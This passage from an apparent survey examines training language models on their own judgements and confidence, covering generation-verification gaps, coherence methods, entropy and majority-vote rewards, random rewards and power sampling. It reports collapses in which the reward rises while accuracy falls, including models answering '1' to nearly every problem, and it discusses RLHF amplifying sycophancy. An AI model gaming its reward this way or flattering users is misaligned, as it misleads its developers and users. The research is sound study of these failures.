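Young's numerical example has two dimensions, with true safety pointing along (1, 0). The starting model's writing direction is (0.1, 0.995), so safety hardly affects what it writes. A good judging prompt selects the direction (0.95, 0.31), and training with β = 1 raises the safety component of the writing direction from 0.1 to 0.63, after rescaling to length one. A bad judging prompt selects (−0.8, 0.6) and lowers the component to −0.40, so the trained model favours unsafe responses. Young warns that even a harmless-looking request for "authenticity" might have this effect.

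The theory cannot settle whether training creates values, because it assumes the relevant directions already exist after pretraining. Under this assumption, training can give a direction more influence over what the model writes, but it cannot add a standard that the network did not already represent. The added influence may reverse a ranking or extend a standard to new prompts. The theory's explanation of why models judge better than they write also assumes that the judging prompt selects a direction very close to people's true values, which is much of what needed explaining.

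The judging prompt adds information from outside the response distribution. If a different prompt had led the model in the opening example to give scores of 3, 0 and 0, the first response would have ended at 95% instead of 10%. The same starting probabilities can lead to opposite outcomes, depending on what the developers asked. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) makes a similar observation about constitutional AI, in which a language model judges outputs by a written list of principles. It notes that designers usually choose principles specific enough to carry some of their own preferences. Because the judging prompt then supplies new information about those preferences, the data-processing inequality does not limit the model to what it already knew about them. The model still interprets the prompt using what it learned earlier.

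### When judging improves the answers

Since a self-judging model can move toward almost any response it samples, whether it improves depends on how good its judgements are. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the generation-verification gap,

$$\text{gap}=J(f_w)-J(f)$$

where J is the average true quality of a model's responses, f is the model, and f_w is the distribution obtained by multiplying each response's probability by a weight based on the model's own verdict and rescaling. In the opening example, if only the third response is correct, accuracy rises from 20% to 83% and the gap is 63 percentage points. If only the first is correct, accuracy falls from 50% to 10% and the gap is −40 points. For training to help, the sampled responses must differ in quality, the verdicts must favour the better ones, and the trained model must reproduce the reweighted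 distribution closely enough that training errors do not cancel the gain.

Song and colleagues found that the gap varies greatly between tasks. On trivia questions, every Qwen-2 model they tested had a gap below one percentage point, even though the largest answered 41% of the questions correctly. A model that has not learned a fact gains little from checking its answer. On small sudoku puzzles, the largest model solved only 9% but had a gap of 17 points, while the smaller models had almost no gap. When the researchers trained models repeatedly on school mathematics, the gap shrank to nearly zero within two or three rounds. Further rounds might still change such a model, but its verdicts would no longer identify better answers.

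The gap is positive exactly when the weights and true quality are positively correlated among the model's responses, averaged over prompts. Under Tomihari and Sato's covariance rule, the counterpart for log-probability rewards, a little more sharpening helps only if true quality tends to rise with the self-reward. As a control, they sampled from the power distribution of a network with random parameters, whose output probabilities are unrelated to correctness. This raised the self-reward, but accuracy stayed at zero.

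Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a version that covers judgement rewards too, because it holds for any reward and any measurable behaviour g:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{after}}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{before}}[g]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\!\left(g,\,e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

The covariance and average on the right are taken over the starting model's responses. If g is true quality, the left side is the generation-verification gap for this kind of update. If g is a trait such as sycophancy, the formula predicts whether the update will increase the trait, even if the judging prompt never mentions it. This makes the formula useful for studying values, where people don't agree on a measure of true quality.

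The strength of the penalty can change the direction of the effect as well as its size. Suppose half of a model's answers are frank and always score 2, while the other half are flattering and score 1 nine times in ten and 5 the rest of the time. The flattering answers average only 1.4. With a strong penalty (β = 4), training reduces their share slightly, from 50% to 48%. With a weaker penalty (β = 1), their share rises to 70%, because the few that score 5 make up most of the exponentially weighted total. Average scores alone are not enough to predict which kind of answer will become more common.

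### Making scattered judgements consistent

A model's verdicts can disagree with one another as well as with its answers. *Position* (2026) treats self-judged training as one of several ways of using consistency as a training signal, in this case consistency between a response and the model's verdict on it. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, develop a mathematical theory of consistency across many questions. They define the coherence of a set of answers, one for each question, as

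$$\chi=\sum_n \log_2 P(a_n\mid a_1,\dots,a_{n-1})$$

Each term measures how predictable one answer is when the prompt contains the earlier questions and answers. If the model's probabilities followed the rules of probability exactly, the sum would be the logarithm of the joint probability of the whole set of answers, and the order of the questions would not matter. Language models follow these rules only approximately.

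To search for a coherent set, the software picks a question at random, draws a new answer to it with all the other current answers in the prompt, and repeats. Qiu and colleagues use this procedure to relate three existing methods:

- In debate, two copies of a model argue opposite sides, and each revises its argument in response to the other's. This is the same search with only two "questions", one for each side.
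- In bootstrapping, the model answers questions one after another, with its earlier answers as examples. This approximates the search when the search concentrates only weakly on the most coherent sets.
- Internal coherence maximization, which later experiments apply to real judgements, looks for labels that are each predictable from all the others. Its objective is a close variant, because each label depends on the whole set and not just on those before it.

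Their example uses sauces to show how coherence can overturn individual answers. Asked what to put on a burger, a model assigns 30% probability to mayonnaise, 35% to mustard and 35% to something else. For fries, it assigns 30% to mayonnaise, 35% to ketchup and 35% to something else. But people who like mayonnaise on one tend to like it on the other, so the pair "mayonnaise, mayonnaise" has a joint probability of 30%, while the four pairs without mayonnaise have 17.5% each. Mayonnaise for both is therefore the most coherent pair, although it is not the most likely answer to either question.

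This search applies the power distribution to whole sets of answers instead of single responses. It sharpens the distribution over sets in the narrow sense, so the sets stay in the same order when ranked by probability, but individual answers can change rank. For the same reason, the stock answer "Always" overtook the more common "Sometimes" in the lying example.

Moral judgements could change in the same way. Suppose a model asked only about lobsters calls cruelty to them acceptable 60% of the time, but calls it wrong 90% of the time if the prompt includes its own condemnations of cruelty to fish and crabs. A search that keeps those condemnations will usually reverse the answer about lobsters. But if three lenient answers have a higher joint probability than three condemnations, the search might instead keep the lenient answer about lobsters and reverse the other two. The starting model's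 associations determine which answers change to make the set consistent. The model could end up reliably applying a standard it had applied only erratically, but every step would rely on probabilities it already had.

Theorem 5.5 of the paper concerns a setting in which people supply correct answers to N of the questions. The learner picks the set of answers that fits these labels best, minus a penalty for sets that take many bits to describe, where improbable sets take more bits. Write P for the distribution that defines the penalty, Q for the distribution that the correct answers come from, δ for the permitted chance of failure, and L for log₂(1/δ). With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the accuracy of the chosen set is at least

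$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\text{accuracy}]-\sqrt{\frac{2L}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{2+o(1)}{NL}}\;\bigl(H(Q)-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\bigr)$$

where H(Q) is the entropy of Q and o(1) is a quantity that becomes negligible. P appears only in the KL term, so the bound is highest when P is as close as possible to Q. A pretrained language model is the natural choice for P, since it has learned from the largest available sample of what people write.

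The guarantee requires L to be much larger than the number of bits needed to describe a typical set of answers. If a set takes 100 bits and L is 1,000, the bound stays below zero, and is therefore uninformative, until people have labelled more than about 1,600 answers. Qiu and colleagues caution that the method with the best lower bound may not be the best in practice, and they did not compare it with other penalties. They offer only an unproved conjecture for why maximising coherence alone, without an explicit term for fitting the labels, might work as well. Measuring accuracy on values would also require a set of correct moral answers; if Q only describes what people tend to write, an accurate model predicts their opinions.

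Their own tests show that answers can be coherent without being accurate. When they ran the search on school mathematics problems with a small Llama model, it sometimes collapsed into a narrow set of answers. They suspect it was finding sets that were coherent but wrong, and they reduced the problem by drawing half of the new answers with the original prompt instead of the current set.

Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, require a model to give the same distribution of answers to equivalent questions, such as paraphrases, instead of having it grade its own answers. They replace the starting model with the closest model that meets this requirement. They prove that the replacement is closer to an ideal model than the starting model was, provided that the ideal model also meets the requirement and belongs to the permitted family of models.

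The same proof applies to every consistent model in that family, however bad its values. Suppose a model answers yes to a moral question 80% of the time in one wording and 30% in another. If distance is measured by squared differences, the closest consistent model answers yes 55% of the time in both, so the more likely answer to the second wording changes from no to yes. The squared distance to a model that always answers yes falls from 0.53 to 0.405, and the distance to one that always answers no falls from 0.73 to 0.605. Both fall by 0.125, so the guarantee gives no reason to prefer either model. The guarantee also depends on someone deciding which questions are equivalent. This is easy for paraphrases, but treating cruelty to a lobster and cruelty to a dog as the same question already requires a moral judgement.

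## Experiments that reward a model for its own confidence

Researchers usually test confidence rewards on mathematics problems, because they can hide the answers during training and then use them to check for improvement. Several groups did this in 2025 and reported gains close to those from training on the answers. In longer runs, however, confidence kept rising while accuracy fell, and some models eventually gave the same answer to nearly every problem.

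### What the rewards measure

Let y be a response of n tokens, V the vocabulary, and p_t the model's probabilities for the token at position t. Self-certainty, the reward in Intuitor, is the average distance of p_t from the uniform distribution U:

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p_t)=-\frac{1}{n|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{v\in V}\log\bigl(|V|\,p_t(v)\bigr)$$

The token-entropy reward is the average entropy of p_t with its sign reversed:

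$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{v\in V}p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Both rewards rise as the next-token probabilities become less even, but they can rank positions differently. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens. At one position the model gives one token 97% and the others 1% each. At another it gives two tokens 49.99% each and the others 0.01% each. The token-entropy reward is higher at the first position, where one token has nearly all the probability. Self-certainty is higher at the second (3.57 against 2.08) because two of the tokens there are nearly impossible. Entropy training therefore pushes a model to settle on one continuation, while self-certainty training pushes it to rule continuations out. Neither score at a given position depends on which token is then sampled, so an improbable response can still earn a high reward.

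Sequence probability depends only on the tokens in the response:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p_t(y_t)$$

This reward pushes the model toward short, predictable responses. Dividing the logarithm of the product of token probabilities by the number of tokens, n, gives the average log-probability, which several papers call trajectory-level entropy. Using this average as the reward pushes the model toward predictable text of any length.

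The majority-vote reward is r(y) = 1 for responses with the most common final answer and 0 for the others. It pushes the model to reach the same answer every time, regardless of the reasoning it uses. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* that voting cannot score long free-form responses, because it needs final answers that software can compare.

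Most of the experiments below train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the software samples a group of responses, scores them, subtracts the group's average from each score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. Because of the division, a group with almost equal confidence scores can change the model as much as one with very different scores.

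### Early gains

In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with seven responses to each. They compared three rewards: self-certainty, matching the known answer, and matching the most common answer. The table gives the 3B model's scores in per cent. GSM8K and MATH500 test mathematics, while LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval-O test programming, which the training did not cover.

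| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Known answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Training with self-certainty as the reward came within four points of training with known answers on mathematics and did better on programming. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to rewarding the whole response instead of just the final answer. The 1.5B model gained far more, rising from 0.2% to 71.1% on GSM8K, but it had produced repetitive text before training. Problems without answers can hardly have taught it school arithmetic, so most of this gain probably came from learning to finish a readable solution.

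Prabhudesai and colleagues' method, RENT, rewards a model for low token entropy. They tested it on six instruction-tuned models and five benchmarks, training on the test problems without the answers for every benchmark except GSM8K. They also trained the models with a reward for format alone, to check whether RENT was only teaching them to present answers in the expected format. RENT scored higher than the format reward in 25 of the 30 comparisons. Its largest lead was on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 11.0% to 27.0% with RENT and to 15.6% with the format reward. On GSM8K, the one benchmark with separate training problems, five of the six models gained 1.1 points or less, though several had little room to improve.

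*One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits Agarwal and colleagues (2025) with the first study of entropy minimization in this stage of training, but considers their analysis limited. Agarwal and colleagues proposed rewards based on token entropy and on the log-probability of the whole response. The later comparisons described below divide that log-probability by the response's length.

Zuo and colleagues introduced the majority-vote reward as test-time reinforcement learning in *TTRL* (2025). The model trains on the problems it has to solve, using its own majority answers in place of the correct ones. To test how far this can go, He and colleagues trained two mathematics models on AIME 2024. Before training, a majority vote among 1,024 samples was right on 37.3% of the problems for the 1.5B model and 50.8% for the 7B model. After training, single answers were right 48.9% and 68.1% of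 the time.

This result is hard to reconcile with He and colleagues' own theorem, under which training should only make the model certain of its initial majority answer to each problem. If that were all training did, accuracy could not have risen above that of the initial majority vote. The gain over that vote is equivalent to three to six problems in a small sample of 30, but the model must have moved away from its initial majority answer on at least some problems.

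### What longer training does

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for agreeing with the majority of 32 responses. They trained it separately on three sets of problems, and at its peak each version was about twice as accurate on held-out competition problems as the starting model. On DAPO, a hard set of about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at roughly three quarters of the final accuracy from training on known answers. Accuracy then collapsed, just as the reward jumped and the model moved sharply away from its starting distribution. Its responses became nearly random text followed by a stock answer that hardly depended on the question, which earns the maximum reward because the answers always agree.

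*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) documents a similar collapse. Under majority voting, Qwen3-1.7B-Base came to answer "1" to nearly every problem, although that was correct for only about 2.4% of them. Accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, while the average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996.

Sharpening each problem's own distribution, in the narrow sense, cannot produce this collapse, because it would have preserved the right answer wherever that answer was already the most common. Instead, the answer "1" spread across problems, including many that the model had been getting right. This probably happened because the problems share the network's weights. When "1" wins the vote on some problems, the update makes it more likely on others too, and it may then win there as well. *Don't Peek at the Answer* describes "1" as an answer the model already gave often, so training did amplify an existing tendency,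 but that general tendency displaced the model's better answers to particular problems.

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) saw accuracy decline much sooner. They trained Qwen models on 7,500 mathematics problems, using self-certainty, token entropy or average log-probability as the reward. Accuracy rose for about 20 steps in most base models (models without instruction tuning), then fell, eventually below its starting level. A model with extensive mathematical pretraining kept improving.

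They also examined where the early gains came from. The table counts Qwen2.5-3B's correct answers on MATH500.

| Training step | Correct, in the right format | Correct, in the wrong format | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

Zhang and colleagues give 235 as the last total, but their own breakdown adds up to 261, so they seem to have swapped the totals for right and wrong answers. Either way, the model spent the first 20 steps learning to format answers it could already find, then began to lose correct answers.

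Zhang and colleagues link the later decline to words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in reasoning. Models tend to be uncertain at these points, so a confidence reward discourages such words. During self-certainty training, the frequency of these words in Qwen3-1.7B's responses fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps. Based on this correlation, Zhang and colleagues argue that using fewer of these words at first helps the model finish its solutions, but later leads it to commit to its first idea.

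Instruction-tuned models gained little in these experiments. Zhang and colleagues averaged the weights of a base model and an instruction-tuned one in different proportions, and the mixtures with higher initial entropy gained more. Most of RENT's successes with instruction-tuned models, which seem to contradict this, came from training on the test problems. Its small gains on GSM8K, where the training and test problems differed, are closer to what Zhang and colleagues found.

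### Five rewards compared

He et al. compared five confidence rewards by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems. Majority voting initially matched training on known answers, but accuracy later fell while the reward kept rising. They varied the sampling temperature, the number of responses per problem, the KL penalty and the batch size for each update. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

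More responses make a vote more reliable, but they also hastened the collapse. Runs with 32 responses per problem collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight stayed stable for a full pass. A KL penalty with β = 0.005 delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

The rewards failed in three ways:

- Self-certainty and majority voting declined gradually and did not collapse within one pass.
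- Sequence probability led to overly short answers.
- Token entropy and average log-probability led to repetition, because a model can easily predict text that it has just written.

The repetition also departs from narrow sharpening. If a response has 100 tokens with a probability of 70% each, and the model pads it with 100 repeated tokens at 99% each, the average log-probability rises to the equivalent of 83% per token. But the probability of the whole response falls to about 37% of what it was without the padding.

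How soon a model collapsed depended heavily on the model. He and colleagues define the Model Collapse Step as the training step at which the vote's rewards match the true rewards less than 1% of the time. Across seven models, under settings that speed up collapse, it ranged from 14 to 195. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on known answers, and measuring the collapse step took 5.6 times fewer tokens than that training. He and colleagues present the measure as a test that needs no known answers, although their definition uses them. The correlation suggests that the benefit depends largely on what the starting model can already do, which offers some support for the sharpening account.

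Small training sets were an exception to the pattern of collapse. With 32 or 128 problems, majority voting stayed stable for 600 steps, while sets of 512 or more consistently led to collapse. After training on 32 problems, the model's answers to each problem agreed almost completely, but its KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.057, about half that of the model trained on 512. He and colleagues suggest that it learned individual answers instead of a general strategy. Shafayat and colleagues offer a complementary explanation: a problem has no further effect once all the responses to it agree, because they all earn the same reward, whereas a large set keeps supplying problems on which responses still disagree. Both explanations are tentative, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have lacked a formal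 framework for determining when a model's majority votes are reliable.

### Training on one problem and testing on another

To separate the effects of different problems, He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 randomly chosen problems, one at a time, for 100 passes each. The reward was average log-probability. In 22 cases, the model became more confident, but training did not change whether its greedy-decoded answer was right. In the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

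This is broadly what the sharpening account predicts. The reward comes from the model's own probabilities on that problem, so an answer that starts out more likely than the others tends to become even more likely. When He and colleagues trained separately on each of four problems with majority voting, the leading answer's share rose from between 7% and 15% to more than 98% in 50 steps. Even the two corrections fit the account. On those problems, the response with the highest reward was usually right during training, so the starting model may have already favoured the right answer even though greedy decoding missed it, as in the lying example.

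The experiment used only 25 problems, so the true rate of change could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%. The count also leaves out cases where one wrong answer replaced another. Such a change could matter as much as any other for values, which have no answer key.

In a second experiment, He and colleagues chose six problems on which the model's most confident response was mostly wrong. They trained the model on each one separately and tested it on two unseen problems that it initially got wrong. Training reinforced the wrong answers to the six problems, yet the model came to answer both unseen problems correctly.

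The formulas for the ideal update treat each problem separately, so under them the model's answers to unseen problems, which received no rewards, should have stayed the same. Those answers changed because the model uses the same weights for every problem. The sharpening account may therefore describe what happens to a problem that the model trains on, but it does not describe the effects on other problems.

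The choice of test problems limits what this result shows. When He and colleagues trained the model directly on these same two problems, its answers went from wrong to right, so its most confident responses to them already tended to be right. Training on any problem may make the model favor its most confident answers more strongly in general, which would be enough to produce the right answers here. That would still be sharpening, but on problems for which the model received no reward. A stricter test would use unseen problems on which the model was confidently wrong.

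In a related run, He and colleagues trained on 32 problems for which almost all the initial majority votes were wrong. After 100 steps, all the votes were wrong, but accuracy had still improved on two other sets of problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) looks for an explanation in whether the reward errors across the whole batch of problems share a component. Errors that differ from problem to problem may largely cancel out when training combines the updates, but an error that many problems share, such as a bias toward the answer "1", would accumulate.

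Training on mathematics with Intuitor also improved programming, which shows that the effects can carry over between subjects. They might also extend to moral questions, but none of these experiments measured the models' values.

### Attempts to keep confidence tied to accuracy

One remedy is to stop training before the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues found that known answers for 1% of the DAPO problems were enough to find when performance peaked. They also found that taking all the majority votes from the starting model and keeping them fixed worked about as well as updating them at every step and was more stable, which suggests that the starting model's votes already supplied most of the benefit. But fixed votes do not always prevent a collapse. When He and colleagues made 1,024 updates from a single round of votes, accuracy on held-out problems fell to zero.

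Training on easier problems also helped. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on the third of DAPO problems where its answers agreed most often. Its accuracy held up for three passes and reached a level comparable to training on the full set with known answers.

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of the problem to averaging confidence across a response. A high average can hide uncertain steps in the reasoning, and rewarding it can encourage confident repetition. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained with Intuitor, average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 between training steps 30 and 80, while accuracy on validation problems fell from 73.43% to zero. In one response from late in training, the model repeatedly checked the divisors of 284 but left out 142, although it had already calculated that 284/2 = 142.

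The SIF method ranks the tokens in each response by self-certainty and compares responses at ten places in these rankings, from the most certain tokens to the least. One response beats another if it wins at least eight of the ten comparisons. A response earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others in its group, and 0 otherwise. The software leaves out responses that are too short to compare and groups in which every response earns the same reward.

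Across 12 benchmarks, SIF raised Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy from 39.18% to 45.29% by the end of training, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's from 24.02% to 39.19%. Intuitor's best checkpoints reached 43.46% and 34.48%. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, SIF gained only 1.5 points, less than majority voting did. The strict comparisons seem to matter, because when Lu and colleagues instead rewarded the two most confident responses in each group, accuracy peaked at 75.89% and then fell to 6.14%. The decline was slower with SIF, but accuracy on its training batches still fell from 75.2% midway through training to 71.1% at the end.

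Other methods change the majority vote or the update that follows it. *Don't Peek at the Answer* excludes the final answer's tokens from the update, so the vote can directly reinforce only the reasoning, not an answer such as "1". *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out other answers. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) describes majority voting as a race between the leading answers. If its title is right, these corrections must come near the start of training.

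*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) finds that a fixed bonus for rare answers prevents collapse if it is added before GRPO divides by the rewards' standard deviation, but not if it is added afterwards. This is probably because the division enlarges reward differences more when more responses agree. If seven of eight agree, a one-point difference becomes about 3, and if 31 of 32 agree, it becomes about 5.7. The division also enlarges a bonus added earlier, but a bonus added afterwards stays the same size and so has less effect as agreement grows. The bonus works directly against sharpening, but the preference for variety comes from the developers.

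*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a tool to check the model's attempts before counting their answers as votes. This can stop a popular wrong answer from gaining votes each round, but the reward no longer comes from the model alone. Such checks work for arithmetic, but most questions about values have no comparable tool.

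## Comparisons with sampling, random rewards and outside rewards

A model that scores higher after training on its own confidence may have gained a new ability or become more reliable at using one it already had. Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities by changing one part of the procedure at a time.

Researchers can skip the training and choose more carefully among the starting model's outputs. If the untrained model matches the trained one, the ability was already there. A failure to match is less conclusive, because the search may have been poor. Researchers can also keep the training but replace the self-reward with a random one. A random reward carries no information about the response, so any gain it produces cannot come from the model's judgement. If the model improves more when an external reward replaces the self-reward, sharpening has a limit.

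### Sampling more carefully

Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses to each prompt from a model, without further training, and kept the one to which the model gave the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this was often more accurate than greedy decoding. In one of the models, Phi-3.5-Mini, correct solutions to mathematics problems were noticeably more probable than wrong ones, which explains why choosing the most probable response helped. Fine-tuning some of the models on the selected responses also raised accuracy, so training can build the benefit of this selection into the model.

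In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to sample from the power distribution, which is also the target of KL-penalised training on log-probability. Their power of 4 corresponds to β = 1/3. Sampling from it directly would require adding up the probabilities of all possible responses, so they used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio of two responses' probabilities.

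1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The software picks a random position in the response so far, and the model rewrites everything from there on.
3. The new version x′ replaces the old version x with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\ \left(\frac{p(x')}{p(x)}\right)^{4}\frac{q(x\mid x')}{q(x'\mid x)}\right\}$$

4. After ten such attempts the model writes the next block, and the process repeats until the response ends.

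Here p is the starting model's probability and q(x′|x) is the chance that a rewrite of x produces x′. The first ratio favours the more probable version, and the second corrects for some versions coming up more often as rewrites. On mathematics problems the procedure generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The table compares it with GRPO training on mathematics problems with known answers. HumanEval tests programming, and the figures are percentages.

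| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 40.0 | 21.3 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 47.8 | 58.5 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 50.8 | 73.2 |
| GRPO training | 78.5 | 53.7 | 40.6 | 13.4 |

For the Qwen model, power sampling recovers 87% of the gain from training in mathematics and outperforms training in programming. Lowering the temperature alone takes less compute and recovers 67% of the mathematics gain. The Phi results are less informative than they look because training barely changed that model's mathematics performance and worsened its programming, which made the trained model easy to outperform.

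Karan and Du also tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has no answer key. Instead, GPT-4-turbo judges responses to everyday requests against its own. Power sampling raised Qwen2.5-7B's win rate from 7.05% to 8.59%, compared with 7.62% for the trained model. For Phi, low-temperature sampling did slightly better than power sampling. More probable responses may win slightly more often, but the differences are small.

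Later samplers are faster. The one in *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates its rewriting on places where the model is uncertain, and reaches 75.8% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But power sampling has done badly on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Karan and Du's sampler scored 9.6% on the 2024 AIME competition problems with Qwen3-4B-Base, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling, 16.7% for greedy decoding and 23.1% for the same model after training on known answers.

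This does not prove that the starting model lacked the ability. On AIME, power sampling raised the share of responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4% and doubled the share that ended in repetition. Responses to these problems run to thousands of tokens, so ten rewrites per block may be far too few to find the most probable responses.

### Rewarding at random

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and varied only what earned a reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

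| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The known answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A majority answer, on problems where the majority was wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

On this model, the majority-vote reward beat the coin-flip reward by less than six points, so about four fifths of the gain from self-judged training did not depend on the model's judgement.

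Random rewards can surprisingly change a model, even though GRPO subtracts the group's average from each reward, so they push each response up as often as down. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a safeguard that stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set proportion. Suppose the limit is 20%. A token with a probability of 90% can't rise by a fifth, so clipping never blocks its gains, but it does block losses below 72%. A token with a probability of 1% is limited in both directions, at 1.2% and 0.8%. The upward and downward pushes on the common token therefore don't cancel, and its probability drifts upward.

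When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, although the results of individual runs still rose or fell by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly concludes that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the model's entropy. The training algorithm can therefore sharpen a model regardless of the reward.

Whether random rewards help depends on how the model already solves problems. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. Averaged over the different rewards, 58% of the model's improvement came from problems on which it switched from prose to code. Forcing it to begin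 with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training.

The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. Llama and OLMo models, which do not tend to write code that helps them solve problems, gained little or nothing from most of the spurious rewards. TTRL, the majority-vote method from the confidence experiments, also worked consistently on Qwen models and often failed on the others.

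Memorisation may explain part of the Qwen results. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with random rewards, inverted rewards and rewards for wrong majority answers. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have seen, only accurate rewards produced steady gains. Shao and colleagues' data also fit this explanation. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, which postdates the models' training data, no reward except the one based on known answers added more than 4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches the network for the circuits that retrieve memorised answers. However, it classes problems as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

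The clipping result suggests that experiments on values would need a control trained with random rewards. If a starting model is usually deferential, GRPO might make it more deferential under any reward. A rise in deference after self-judged training would be evidence about the model's judgements only if it were larger than the rise under random rewards.

### Understated starting scores

In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on this kind of training, including *Spurious Rewards* and three on confidence rewards. Most of the papers reported a score for the starting model well below the one in official releases or standardised evaluations. Some trained models scored lower than their starting models do when evaluated properly. Chandak and colleagues argue that correct answer formats, recommended sampling settings and a few worked examples in the prompt could have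 produced the same improvement without training.

Chandak and colleagues put Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score on MATH-500 at about 64%, while Shao and colleagues put it at 49.4%. With the higher starting score, the gain from coin-flip rewards shrinks from 21 points to about 6 or 7, and the gain from majority-vote rewards shrinks from 27 to about 12. These smaller figures are rough because they compare scores from two different test setups, and the setup that gave the higher starting score might also raise the trained models' scores. Checking this would require retesting the trained models, but Chandak and colleagues could not find published weights for them.

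The starting score depends heavily on the prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's group, reports that a meaningless prompt improved this model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as the coin-flip reward did. An early gain from a confidence reward is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to reason better. Such a gain still fits the sharpening account, since the model evidently had the ability before training.

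### Four objectives in one training setup

Papers differ in their models, data and algorithms as well as their rewards, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) removed most of the other differences by using the same reinforcement-learning code for four objectives, with eight responses to each problem. In the table, π is the starting model's distribution, α is the power to which training raises it, and r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

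| Objective | Reward | KL penalty toward | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | r | none | only correct responses |
| Tilted sampling | r | π^α | π^α · e^(r/β), rescaled |
| Distribution sharpening | log π | none | the single most probable response |
| Tempered sampling | none | π^α | π^α, rescaled |

The task reward should have an advantage when the correct answer starts out unlikely. Like a judge's score, it can make that answer more likely than the others, whereas a log-probability reward makes it even less likely. When the correct answer is already the most likely one, both the task reward and the log-probability reward favour it.

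Mittal and colleagues trained two models with three billion parameters for 500 steps and tested them on two sets of moderately hard mathematics problems, Math500 and Minerva. They also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a newer model with four billion parameters, for 1,000 steps and tested it on competition problems from AIME and HMMT. The table gives the percentage of single answers that were correct. Beam search, like power sampling, involves no further training. It extends the four most probable partial responses at each step.

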